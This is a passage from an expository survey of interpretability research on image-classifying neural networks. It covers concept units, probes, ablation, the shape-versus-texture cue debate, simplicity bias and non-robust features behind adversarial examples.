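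Räz (2023) gives a real example of such shared use in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*. A network trained to recognise scenes had a unit for airplanes that helped it recognise both airfields and hangars. Räz also suggests that the features in a layer may depend on one another as colour words do. Adding a colour word to a language changes what the others cover. In a network, the classes to be learned and the available space might similarly affect what each feature covers, though Räz offers this only as an analogy.

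On another theory, a unit represents whatever explains why relying on it was successful. This allows for mistakes, because a unit can respond in conditions that differ from those of its past successes. During training, the unit's activity reduced the loss on the 90 snowy photographs labelled "wolf" and increased it on the 5 snowy ones labelled "husky". Relying on the unit therefore succeeded only when the photograph showed a wolf, so its response to a husky in snow is a mistake. But one could equally say that the unit succeeded by responding to snow, which usually appeared with wolves. Philosophers have had the same dispute about frogs, which snap at any small dark thing that moves. Some hold that the frog's visual cells represent flies or food, and others that they represent small dark moving things.

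The same problems arise with a real unit that Zhou and colleagues followed in a scene network, which responded to roads early in training and to cars later. If a unit represents whatever it correlates with, this one first represented roads and then cars. But if what it represents depends on what makes the network succeed, it may have been a poor detector of something else from the start. The white-dog unit is even harder to label. In the experiment that included it, 117 of the 256 units changed labels, and for most of these the old and new concepts were alike in shape, texture or colour. The white-dog unit may have represented some white pattern all along, in which case neither "dog" nor "waterfall" was right.

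Even if the theories disagree about what the unit represents, calling a husky a wolf is wrong because the answer doesn't match the label. Interpreting the unit as a snow detector is more useful for explaining the mistake. The unit detected snow correctly, but the readout gave snow too much weight as evidence for wolves. This explanation lets us predict errors on huskies in snow and wolves on grass, while calling the unit a "wolf detector" doesn't. The unit can still be wrong about snow, for instance if it responds to a beach.

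### What example images leave open

Räz distinguishes the extension of a concept, which is everything that falls under it, from its meaning, which includes its connections with other concepts. For example, cats are animals and usually have fur. Researchers identify concepts in networks mainly through examples, which are only part of an extension and can fit many meanings. Räz suggests that a network may detect a shiny tube with horizontal bars where people see an airplane. This is a version of W. V. Quine's argument that observing what someone points to can't settle exactly what they are referring to.

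Choosing from a fixed list of concepts adds another problem, because the best explanation on the list may be false if the true one is missing. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen called this the "bad lot" problem. Concept activation vectors, which are directions that separate examples of a concept from other images, let people define any concept they like, but they still have to supply examples. Synthetic images that strongly activate a unit remove the need for examples, but someone still has to interpret them.

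Räz recommends checking whether several independent methods agree, and building artificial datasets in which features such as body parts and textures are labelled. The edited photographs of Klotz and colleagues are a step in this direction. Removing the snow from one copy of a photograph and the wolf from another would show which of the two the unit depends on. It would not rule out that the unit represents white ground rather than snow. Testing that would require a photograph of a white beach. Each experiment excludes some possible contents, but no finite set of images excludes them all. In practice, it is often enough to exclude those that would lead to different decisions on the images the network will be used on.

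### Abstraction and the regress objection

How can a network group a chair seen from the front with the same chair seen from above, when the two pictures have few pixels in common? Buckner's *Empiricism without Magic* connects this question with an old problem in philosophy. John Locke held that people form general ideas from particular things they have experienced. He described the general idea of a triangle as neither equilateral nor scalene, but "all and none of these at once". George Berkeley ridiculed this because nobody can picture such a triangle. He and David Hume thought that people reason instead with particular triangles that stand for all the others. They still had to explain how the mind picks suitable examples, which Hume attributed to "a kind of magical faculty in the soul".

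On Buckner's interpretation, a general idea can be a region in a space where similar things lie close together, rather than a picture. At first, the regions for different categories are tangled, because size, position and angle affect the pixels more than the category does. Each layer of a convolutional network transforms the space so that these differences matter less, which Buckner calls transformational abstraction. Pooling helps by making the network less sensitive to small shifts, and several layers together do the same for larger ones. If a system could also run such transformations in reverse, it could produce particular examples from a general category, which would explain Hume's "magical" faculty.

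Buckner's account explains well how a network can come to treat different views of a thing alike. Buckner claims only that networks form subjective representations of categories, not that they have concepts in the full sense, with objective standards of correctness that different people share. But the wolf unit raises the question of correctness, because transformations that bring snowy scenes together would also bring most of the wolves together, and the account doesn't determine which category the network has formed.

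Critics have revived an objection that Edmund Husserl made to the empiricists. Things are always similar in some respect, such as colour or shape. If similarity is to explain how we get the general idea of a triangle, we have to say in what respect triangles are similar. Answering "in being triangular" is circular, because it uses the idea that needed explaining. Answering that their shapes are similar raises the same question about that similarity, which leads to a regress. The critics conclude that a convolutional network on its own captures only mixtures of similar appearances. To represent objects, they argue, it would also need a way to express identity and number, so that it could distinguish, for example, the same wolf seen twice from two similar wolves.

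This objection fails against the mechanism. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss, and the weights determine which differences between images the network ignores. The network therefore doesn't need a prior specification of how two images are similar, and no regress arises. The objection is stronger when it concerns content. The people who labeled the images already had the category "wolf", and similarity among the images doesn't settle whether the network has grouped them by the animal or by the ground.

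### Stand-ins for concepts

*Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024) proposes a position between the claims that networks have concepts and that they merely fit curves to data. A functional concept proxy is something that plays the same causal roles as a concept in every task within some set, but fails to do so in at least one task outside that set. Boge cites Network Dissection as evidence that networks develop such proxies by themselves.

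Boge compares networks with a modest idea of concepts that doesn't require language. One of Boge's examples is a parrot, Alex, that could report whether two objects were the same or different in colour or shape, even with objects it had never seen. To do this, Alex had to separate these properties and recombine them. People can also enrich a concept by connecting it with others, as biology students do when they learn a new field. Boge doubts that current training methods give networks this flexibility, because the methods minimise a single loss fixed in advance. Boge also mentions that some human reasoning with concepts involves conscious imagery, and that there is little evidence that current networks are conscious.

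The wolf unit fits the definition if T is limited to sorting photographs in which snow and label agree, as they do in 185 of the 200 training photographs. It can stand in for a wolf concept on these, but it fails on a husky in snow. The definition is permissive, because almost any useful signal is a proxy for something if T is narrow enough. Boge answers "presumably yes" when asked whether an automatic door with an electric eye has a proxy for "person", with the difference that people built it in. Calling a unit a proxy for "wolf" is therefore informative only if one also specifies the photographs on which it can stand in for the concept.

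Networks may also develop proxies for features that nobody has a concept for. Some networks succeed by using cues that fail on new data. Researchers call such a network a "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. Boge uses "Actually Smart Hans" for a network whose unfamiliar features still work on new data. Räz also allows for such features, but notes that some useful patterns may instead be artefacts, a possibility Buckner has discussed.

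## How can one tell whether a decision used a feature?

Suppose a network labels a photograph "car", and someone wants to know whether it relied on the wheels. Evidence can support three claims. The first is that the activations of some layer contain enough information to work out that the photograph shows wheels. The second is that a unit or direction in that layer responds to wheels. The third is that the output depends on that response, so the score for "car" would change without it. The first two can be true without the third, so only the third means that the decision used the wheels.

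### Decoding a feature from a layer

To find out whether a layer contains information about a feature, researchers usually train a linear probe, a small classifier that takes the layer's activations, h, and computes ŷ = g(Wh + b), where W and b are the probe's own weights and g turns the sums into probabilities. The network's weights stay fixed. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the method and reported that the classes become easier to separate in deeper layers.

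A probe can detect information that the network does not use. Suppose a layer has one unit for roundness, r, and one for redness, c, and the readout computes the "wheel" score as r + 0 × c. A probe can read the colour perfectly from c, yet changing c would not affect the score. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes such information as "leftover" from earlier processing.

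A probe can recover a feature that the network does not use. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, showed this with artificial pictures in which shape, texture and colour varied independently. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to name one of the three, then trained probes to recover the other two, which could not help with the task. Training had made these two harder to decode, but the probes still did better than the 14.3% expected from guessing. In an untrained AlexNet with random weights, a probe could recover colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found the same problem in language models, where probes recovered even a property that the experimenters had assigned as random noise.

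The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) explains that some researchers prefer linear probes because a more complex probe might compute a feature that the network never computes. But even a linear probe can find a direction that later layers ignore.

### Prominent features and used features

A feature can account for little of a layer's activity and still matter as much to the output as one that accounts for far more. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, using tasks that gave each feature its own output. In the simplest, a small fully connected network received 32 numbers, each 0 or 1. One output had to copy a particular input, and the other had to report whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned both tasks perfectly. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) reported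 in *Representation biases* that, in the layer just before the outputs, the easy feature (the copied input) explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one (whether the sum was odd) only about 5%.

The outputs depended on both features. For each feature, Lampinen's group computed the difference in average activations between inputs with and without it, then added this difference to the activations or subtracted it from them. They could reverse the network's answer about either feature on every test input without changing its answer about the other. The hard feature required a smaller change because it accounted for less of the network's activity.

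A summary of the layer's main patterns can therefore miss a feature that the network uses. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the two principal components with the most variance, the network's accuracy stayed perfect on the easy feature but fell to chance on the hard one. Sparse autoencoders have a similar weakness, because their training favors reconstructing whatever varies most. An autoencoder that reconstructs 95% of the variation could miss the hard feature entirely.

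Among convolutional networks that reported an object's colour, shape and texture, plain networks represented colour most strongly in their last pooling layer, while ResNets, which have shortcuts between layers, represented shape most strongly. When the pictures contained three objects and the task included comparing two of them, both kinds of network represented colour and texture more strongly than shape. How strongly a network represented a feature thus depended on the architecture and the task, even though every feature had its own output.

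Prominence does affect what a new readout learns. Lampinen's group trained classifiers on the small network's activations to predict a label that both features predicted equally well. When both features were reliable predictors, the classifiers relied more on the easy one.

### Removing units

Showing that a unit responds to a feature does not show that the unit affects the output. *LINE* (2026) describes using an image generator to remove volcanoes or steam trains from photographs, after which the activations of the matching ResNet-50 units fell almost to zero. This is good evidence about what activates the units, but not about how they affect the class scores. To test that effect, researchers use ablation, which usually means setting a unit's activation to zero and measuring how the output changes.

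Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than others. They measured each unit's selectivity as

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for its preferred class and μ_rest its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 3 for dogs and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. They then set units to zero one at a time and recorded how much the loss on test images rose.

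A unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance. The rank correlation between selectivity and the damage done by removing the unit was 0.095 in a fully connected network for handwritten digits. It was −0.428 in an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, where the more selective units tended to matter less. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later ones showed no relationship. In a ResNet trained on ImageNet, removing selective units again did no more damage than removing others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units "may be misleading", though they noted that they had measured selectivity for classes, not features.

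Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the experiment but recorded the accuracy for each class. In an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered it by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points. In an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, removing a wheel unit lowered accuracy most for classes in which wheels are an important part.

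These results are compatible with those of Morcos and colleagues, because overall accuracy is an average over all the classes. If removing a unit lowers accuracy on one class by 50 percentage points and leaves the other 364 classes unchanged, overall accuracy falls by 50/365, or about 0.14 points. Zhou and colleagues found that, within the same network, removing more selective units reduced overall accuracy less but reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class more.

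Whichever unit is removed, one of the 365 classes will be affected most, and that worst result could look bad by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore also removed random directions. This harmed the worst-affected class less than removing a single unit did, so chance can't explain the whole effect.

What a unit responds to also gives some information about which decisions use it. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict, from a unit's overlap with labelled concepts, which scene class would be harmed most by removing the unit. On networks it had not seen, the classifier was right for 38.7% of the units, compared with about 0.3% for guessing among 365 classes. Because it was still wrong for most units, the concept a unit matches can help in choosing what to ablate, but the ablation is still needed to check whether a decision used the unit.

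### Twenty units for ski resorts

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, removed groups of units from a VGG-16 trained on the same 365 kinds of scene. For each class, they ranked the 512 units in the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one alone reduced accuracy for that class. They ranked the units using training images, then measured the effect of removing groups on separate validation images. In the test for ski resorts, half the images showed ski resorts and half showed other scenes, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

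| Units in the last convolutional layer | Ski resort or not | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| Without the 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not reported |
| Without the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four units most important for recognising ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing the 20 most important units almost destroyed the network's ability to recognise ski resorts but hardly affected its overall accuracy. Keeping only those 20 almost destroyed overall accuracy but hardly affected recognition of ski resorts. The pattern was similar across all 365 classes. Removing the 20 most important units for each class reduced average accuracy on the two-way test to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 percentage points.

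This is strong evidence that the network uses a small group of units for each class. It doesn't show which of these units determined its decision about a particular photograph, because accuracy is an average over many photographs. Finding that out requires comparing the scores for that photograph with and without the units.

The experiment also does not show that networks need selective units. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) penalised class selectivity in the training loss. A ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 lost no accuracy when its average selectivity was reduced by a factor of 2.5, and only about two percentage points when selectivity was almost zero. In a ResNet trained on a small version of ImageNet, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than two percentage points.

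### When two features are each enough

Removing one feature at a time (single ablation) can fail to reveal a feature that the network uses. Suppose a network answers "car" when its evidence adds up to at least 1, and that in one photograph the wheels and the windows each contribute 1. Removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, even though the network counts both as evidence.

| Removed | Total | Answer |
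|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | Car |
| Wheels | 1 | Car |
| Windows | 1 | Car |
| Both | 0 | Not a car |

Removing either feature alone doesn't change the decision, but removing both reverses it. Someone who tested the features one at a time would wrongly conclude that the network used neither. Measuring the total would reveal each feature's contribution, because removing either one lowers the total from 2 to 1. But if a later layer capped the total at 1, the capped score would stay the same after either removal.

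The gradient would miss both features too, because a small change in either one has no effect while the total is above the cap. A method called Integrated Gradients avoids this by increasing both activations together from 0 to their actual values and averaging the gradient along the way. The gradient is 1 for the first half, while the total is below the cap, and 0 for the second half. The average is ½, so each feature contributes ½ × 1 = ½, and the two contributions add up to the capped score of 1.

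In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) applied this method to units inside ResNet-50, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. Fewer units made large contributions than had high activations, and some highly active units lowered the winning class's score. Melander and colleagues then looked for groups of units that tended to contribute together. When they removed 2% of a layer's units, chosen from the two groups most closely associated with black widow spiders, accuracy for that class fell sharply while other classes were largely unaffected. Choosing units by contribution rather than activation also meant that fewer had to be removed before the network stopped recognizing a class.

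In *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018), Leino, Sen and colleagues found a similar difference in VGG-16. The original network recognised 14% of the chainsaws in their test. They then kept only some of the 4,096 neurons in the first fully connected layer. The network recognised 71% with the best selection based on the neurons' effect on the output, and 21% with the best selection based on their activation. Neither selection produced any false alarms.

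Redundancy may also explain a result in Sharma's *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Sharma fine-tuned ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, to recognise 70 families of aircraft, and trained a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 latents on its last feature layer. Eight of the latents responded mainly to recognisable things, such as landing gear, cockpits or biplane struts. For each one, Sharma took the 50 image patches that activated it most strongly and either blurred the surrounding region or set the latent to zero.

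| Change | Average fall in the correct class's score | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blurring the region around the latent's strongest response | 4.50 | 22.0% |
| Blurring a random region of the same size | 1.07 | 4.5% |
| Setting the latent to zero everywhere | 0.10 | 0% |

The network clearly used something in these regions, but no single latent was decisive. Sharma suggests that the evidence is spread over several latents and positions. The comparison is not exact, because blurring the landing gear also hides everything around it. The study also covers only eight hand-picked latents in one network. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) reports that setting a group of the most active latents to zero sharply reduced a vision transformer's accuracy, which fits Sharma's suggestion.

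Testing every combination of units quickly becomes impractical, because 20 units already allow over a million. *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation* (2025) proposes sampling the combinations instead, favouring those with which the network still succeeds. A combination that gives 95% accuracy has odds of success of 19 to 1, so the method samples it about 20 times as often as one that gives 50%. *FaCT* (2025) removes concepts one at a time, in order of their measured contribution. On ImageNet, this order reduced class scores and accuracy faster than orders based on other measures of importance.

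### States that training never produced

Ablating a feature may put the network in a state that no photograph would cause. Suppose that wheels and car bodies always appear together in the training photographs, so their activations, w and b, are either both 1 or both 0. Let the score for "car" be w − 3 × ReLU(w − b). On every training photograph the second term is zero, so w alone determines the score. But ablating b, by setting it to zero while w is 1, lowers the score from 1 to −2, which makes the car body seem essential. Gradient descent could not have corrected the factor of 3, because the term it multiplies was always zero during training.

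The result also depends on the value that replaces a unit's activation. On CIFAR-10, Morcos and colleagues found that setting units to their average activation did more damage than setting them to zero. This is probably because a selective unit's activation is often zero after the ReLU but seldom near its average.

Another common method, activation patching, replaces part of a network's activity with activity from a different input. The combination may be unrealistic even though each part is realistic. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If the natural states of two units fill a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0), then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural. Combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the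 circle. In experiments on language models, they found that three popular kinds of intervention produced unnatural states.

An unnatural state is harmless if the unnatural part doesn't affect later layers. If W holds the next layer's weights and the intervention adds a change v to the activations h for which Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and later layers stay the same. But the change can mislead the experimenter if it activates a normally inactive pathway. Grant and colleagues constructed networks in which such a pathway produced the output that the experimenter expected, so a successful intervention seemed to confirm the wrong mechanism.

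An intervention can also miss an effect simply because its sign is wrong. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a test on a small artificial network in which a latent matched a known feature but pointed in the opposite direction. Increasing the latent therefore decreased the feature, the final ReLU cut the result off at zero, and the measured effect was 0.0. Correcting the sign revealed an effect.

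Editing the photograph instead of the activations avoids combinations of activations that no picture could produce, because the network computes them all from the same picture. But the edited picture may be unnatural, and Sharma warns that a blurred patch may be unlike anything in the training images. A better test of whether a network uses wheels would compare two realistic photographs of the same car, one with its wheels visible and one with them hidden behind a low wall.

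## Which visual cues do the decisions depend on?

Ablation tests units one at a time or in small groups. Researchers have also asked more broadly which cues a network relies on, where a cue is a kind of information in an image, such as shape, texture, colour or background. Whether convolutional networks recognise objects by their texture while people recognise them by their shape, as is often claimed, depends largely on how one measures a network's reliance on a cue.

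### Images with conflicting cues

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, first tested silhouettes and line drawings, which people recognised much better than networks did. But networks tend to do badly on pictures that look unlike their training photographs, whatever cue is missing. The researchers therefore made images in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with elephant skin. ResNet-50 gave this picture a 64% probability of being an Indian elephant.

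The researchers made the images with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. They combined 160 photographs of objects with 48 pictures of textures to produce 1,280 images from 16 categories, including cats, clocks and bottles. All four networks in the test had classified the original pictures correctly. People saw each image for a fifth of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions didn't tell them whether to go by shape or texture.

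The shape score is n_s / (n_s + n_t), where n_s is the number of answers that match the shape and n_t is the number that match the texture. Answers that match neither are not counted. People scored 95.9%, AlexNet 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. Geirhos and colleagues noted that many of the images were hard for both people and networks.

They then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which mostly preserves an object's outline but makes its texture useless for predicting the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these images scored 81% for shape instead of 22%, so the preference for texture is not built into the architecture. Training on ordinary photographs does little to make a network learn outlines, because small patches are often enough to predict the label. A modified ResNet-50 that can use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels had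 the correct class among its five highest scores for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, but for only 10.0% of the repainted ones when trained and tested on those.

### Problems with the images and the score

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) raises three objections to this design. The texture pictures also contain colours and pieces of outline, so an answer that matches the "texture" may depend on those instead. The texture covers the background as well as the object, which gives it an advantage in a network that adds up evidence from the whole image. The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape when they were unsure.

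The objection about backgrounds has experimental support. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports a test that removed the texture from the background but left it on the object. This raised the shape scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on stylised images had raised scores on the original test. Changing the test alone can therefore change a network's score a great deal.

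Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to identify the shape or the texture in such images. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures. The human preference for shape may therefore arise partly because people could not recognise some of the textures.

The score also doesn't measure how often a network recognises either cue. A network that gets the shape right in 8% of images and the texture in 2% scores 80% for shape, and so does one that gets them right in 80% and 20%. The score also depends on which answers are allowed. When Kim and colleagues let convolutional networks choose from all the classes they had learned, the networks matched the shape in 4% of the conflict images and the texture in 21%, on average. When the researchers allowed only preselected classes,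 the figures were 20% and 30%. Calculated from these averages, the shape score rises from 16% to 40% for the same networks and images.

### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues proposed weakening one cue in an ordinary photograph and measuring how much accuracy remains. To disrupt an object's global shape, they cut the photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the tiles. A 6 by 6 grid, with tiles about 37 pixels wide, also disrupts local shape, such as the outlines of parts. They suppressed texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the photograph to greyscale.

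They tested 20 people and a range of networks on 800 photographs from 16 categories. The table shows what percentage of the original accuracy remained. CLIP is a transformer trained to match pictures with captions.

| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
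| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 95 | 65 | 93 | 97 |
| EfficientNet | 87 | 24 | 89 | 99 |
| CLIP | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

The standard ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy without local shape than without texture. With a modern training procedure, the same architecture retained more than twice as much accuracy without local shape, although EfficientNet did no better than the standard ResNet-50 on this test. Burgert and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks have no inherent bias towards texture and that the older ones depend mainly on local shape.

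They had chosen most of the photographs because a ResNet-50 was especially confident about them, so these were easy cases. They counted an answer as correct only if its probability exceeded 50%. Accepting the most probable category instead raises the figure for local shape from 28% to 36%, which doesn't change the overall pattern. On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the average was 62% with texture suppressed and 24% with local shape suppressed. Texture therefore matters more than the easy photographs suggest, but 88% of the classes depended more on local shape. The exceptions included zebras, spider's webs and guacamole.

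A more serious problem is that the experiment did not suppress the cues equally. By the researchers' own measures, the smoothing filter left 52% of the texture in a photograph, while shuffling 36 tiles left only 18% of the shape. This difference may explain some of the gap between 80% and 28%. Shuffling also creates false edges where the tiles meet. Burgert and colleagues acknowledged that no filter isolates a cue perfectly, but they found similar patterns when they used a blur that left only 35% of the texture and when they rotated the tiles instead of shuffling them.

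A network can favour texture when cues conflict and still classify correctly when texture is suppressed. Suppose it gives a class 3 points for the right texture and 2 for the right shape, and chooses the class with the most points. If the image shows a cat with elephant skin, "elephant" gets 3 points and "cat" gets 2, so the network seems to depend on texture. But for an ordinary cat, "cat" still wins by 2 points to 0 without texture, and by 3 to 0 without shape. The conflict test shows which cue has more influence when the two disagree, while suppression tests whether the network can classify correctly without one of them. As with ablation, suppressing one cue at a time can miss a cue that has a substitute, so Burgert and colleagues also suppressed two at once. Accuracy was highest when only shape remained, lower when only texture remained, and very low when only colour remained.

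Part of the disagreement is about what counts as texture. Geirhos and colleagues define a texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, so a picture filled with bottles counts as a texture even though each bottle has an outline. Burgert and colleagues would count those outlines as local shape. Both sets of results fit a network that depends heavily on small parts of an object and depends less than people do on how those parts are arranged. But if surface patterns such as fur were enough for the standard ResNet-50, shuffling the tiles should have reduced its performance less, because most of the fur would still be there.

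Kim and colleagues tried a third approach, using separate pictures that each show either a shape or a texture as clearly as possible. They scored a network by how highly it ranked the correct class among all classes, so first place scored 1, second ½ and hundredth 1/100. On this test, texture accounted for 0.49 of ResNet-50's combined score for the two cues, compared with 0.77 on the conflict images. The new figure also depends on the choice of images, because the shapes came from ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks, and the textures from ten others, such as strawberries. The test shows that ResNet-50 can use both cues about equally well when each is clear, but not which one it uses to classify a photo of a whole strawberry, where both are present.

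### Medical and satellite images

Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on five medical datasets and five sets of aerial or satellite images. The medical networks usually lost a lot of accuracy when the images were converted to greyscale, as one might expect for stained tissue or skin, where colour can help with diagnosis. Chest X-rays were an exception because they are already greyscale. Suppressing texture lowered accuracy moderately for tissue and blood cells but only a little for skin and retinas.

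On the aerial and satellite images, suppressing texture substantially reduced performance in all five datasets, and removing colour reduced it noticeably. Local shape mattered less than in ordinary photographs. Fields and residential areas have characteristic patterns but no characteristic outline. Networks pretrained on ImageNet depended somewhat more on shape in these images and less on texture and colour. The same architecture can depend on different cues in different domains, so a test on photographs of cars and cats is a poor guide to which cues a network uses in a tissue sample.

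### Why an easy cue can crowd out a harder one

When two cues predict the label equally well, a network may learn to use only one. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues demonstrated this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), using pictures with a handwritten digit in one half and a vehicle in the other. Every picture in one class had a zero and a car, and every picture in the other had a one and a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. Telling a zero from a one is easier than telling a car from a truck. For their artificial data, Shah and colleagues measure how easy a cue is to use by counting the straight pieces needed to form a boundary between the classes.

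The networks were trained on 50,000 pictures that each contained a digit and a vehicle, either of which was enough to give the right answer. Replacing only the digits in test pictures with random ones reduced the networks to guessing, while replacing only the vehicles left their performance unchanged. The networks had learned the easier cue, the digits, and ignored the vehicles, so they fail when the digits are missing or misleading.

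This can happen because training changes a network less as its errors shrink. With cross-entropy loss, the push to raise the correct class's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network already gives that class. Once the digit alone has raised p from 0.5 to 0.99, the push is a fiftieth as strong, so the network learns very slowly about vehicles.

This explains why the cue a network learns first has an advantage, but not which cue it learns first. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a cue's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the class. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network depended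 on the circle's colour more than a statistically ideal classifier would, even when the square's colour was more reliable. They suggest that size may also explain why networks favour backgrounds over the objects in front of them, which are usually smaller.

In experiments with artificial inputs, a linear network had little or no such bias, but adding one layer of ReLU units produced it, and deeper networks had more of it. Hermann and Lampinen had found a similar trade-off in a small network, which relied more on an easy feature that was right 80% of the time than on a hard one that was right 90% of the time. They also trained AlexNet on pictures in which colour and shape predicted the label equally well. After training, shape was harder to decode from some layers than before, so the network had lost some information about shape as well as failing to use it.

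More data can help if the easy cue is sometimes wrong. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) treat learning as a search for the shortest combined description of a rule and the data. A complex rule takes longer to describe, but with enough examples, its better predictions shorten the description of the data enough to make up for this. They found that networks switched from simple to complex features much as this theory predicts. More pictures like Shah's would not help, because the digit always predicts the label, as asphalt does when it lies under every car. Marty and colleagues also warn that a larger dataset can lead a network to learn a complex cue that is unreliable.

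### Predictive features that people can't see

A network can also depend on cues that people do not notice. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a network misclassifies it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that such errors often result from features that predict the label but that a tiny change to the image can reverse. Many researchers had previously regarded the errors as flaws in the networks, caused for instance by too little training data.

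A feature here is any function f(x) that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive. It is robust if that average stays positive even when an adversary makes the most harmful permitted change to each image. Suppose a feature equals y in 90% of images and −y in the other 10%. The average is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the feature is useful. If the adversary can move the feature by 0.3, the average falls to 0.5 and the feature is robust. If the adversary can move it by 1.5, the average falls to −0.7 and the feature points to the wrong class on average.

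Tiny changes across an image can add up to a large change in a filter's weighted sum. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. If a filter covers the whole image and each of its weights is either 1 or −1, changing every number by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, can move the sum by 30.7. By comparison, if the numbers varied independently from image to image with a standard deviation of 0.25, the sum would have a standard deviation of only about 14.

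To test whether such fragile features are useful on ordinary images, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image slightly until a normally trained network assigned it to a different class, then relabelled it as that class. An image might still look like a dog to people but be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these seemingly mislabelled images and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled ones.

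| Training images | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images |
|---|---|
| Normal images and labels | 95.3% |
| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% |
| Altered images, each class always changed to the same other class | 43.7% |
| Guessing | 10% |

The 43.7% accuracy is the stronger evidence, despite being lower. When the new labels are random, the visible dog gives no information about the label, but the alteration might add a faint trace of a visible cat feature, and the network could learn from that. When the labels are changed by a fixed rule, every picture that looks like a dog has the same wrong label, such as "cat". A network that learned from what people can see would call normal dogs "cats" and be wrong almost every time. To get 43.7% right, it must have learned from the slight alterations, and what it learned must also apply to normal images.

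### Replies to the experiment

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, pointed out a flaw in the definition. Suppose a robust feature, a, has a usefulness of 0.8, and a fragile feature, b, has a usefulness of 0 but can be moved by 1.5 by an adversary. If the two are independent, the mixture 0.6a + 0.8b has a usefulness of 0.48, which an adversary can reduce to 0.48 − 1.2 = −0.72 by changing only b. The definition therefore counts the mixture as useful and fragile, although all its usefulness comes from a.

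Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted the point about the definition in *Discussion and Author Responses*, but argued that such mixtures can't explain the experiment because the alteration would reverse only the useless part. A network trained with fixed label changes would then connect the useful part with the wrong class and fail on normal images. They also answered Eric Wallace, who had suggested that the second network merely copies the first. They agreed that it copies the first network's features, but argued that it could not have classified normal images correctly if those features were useless.

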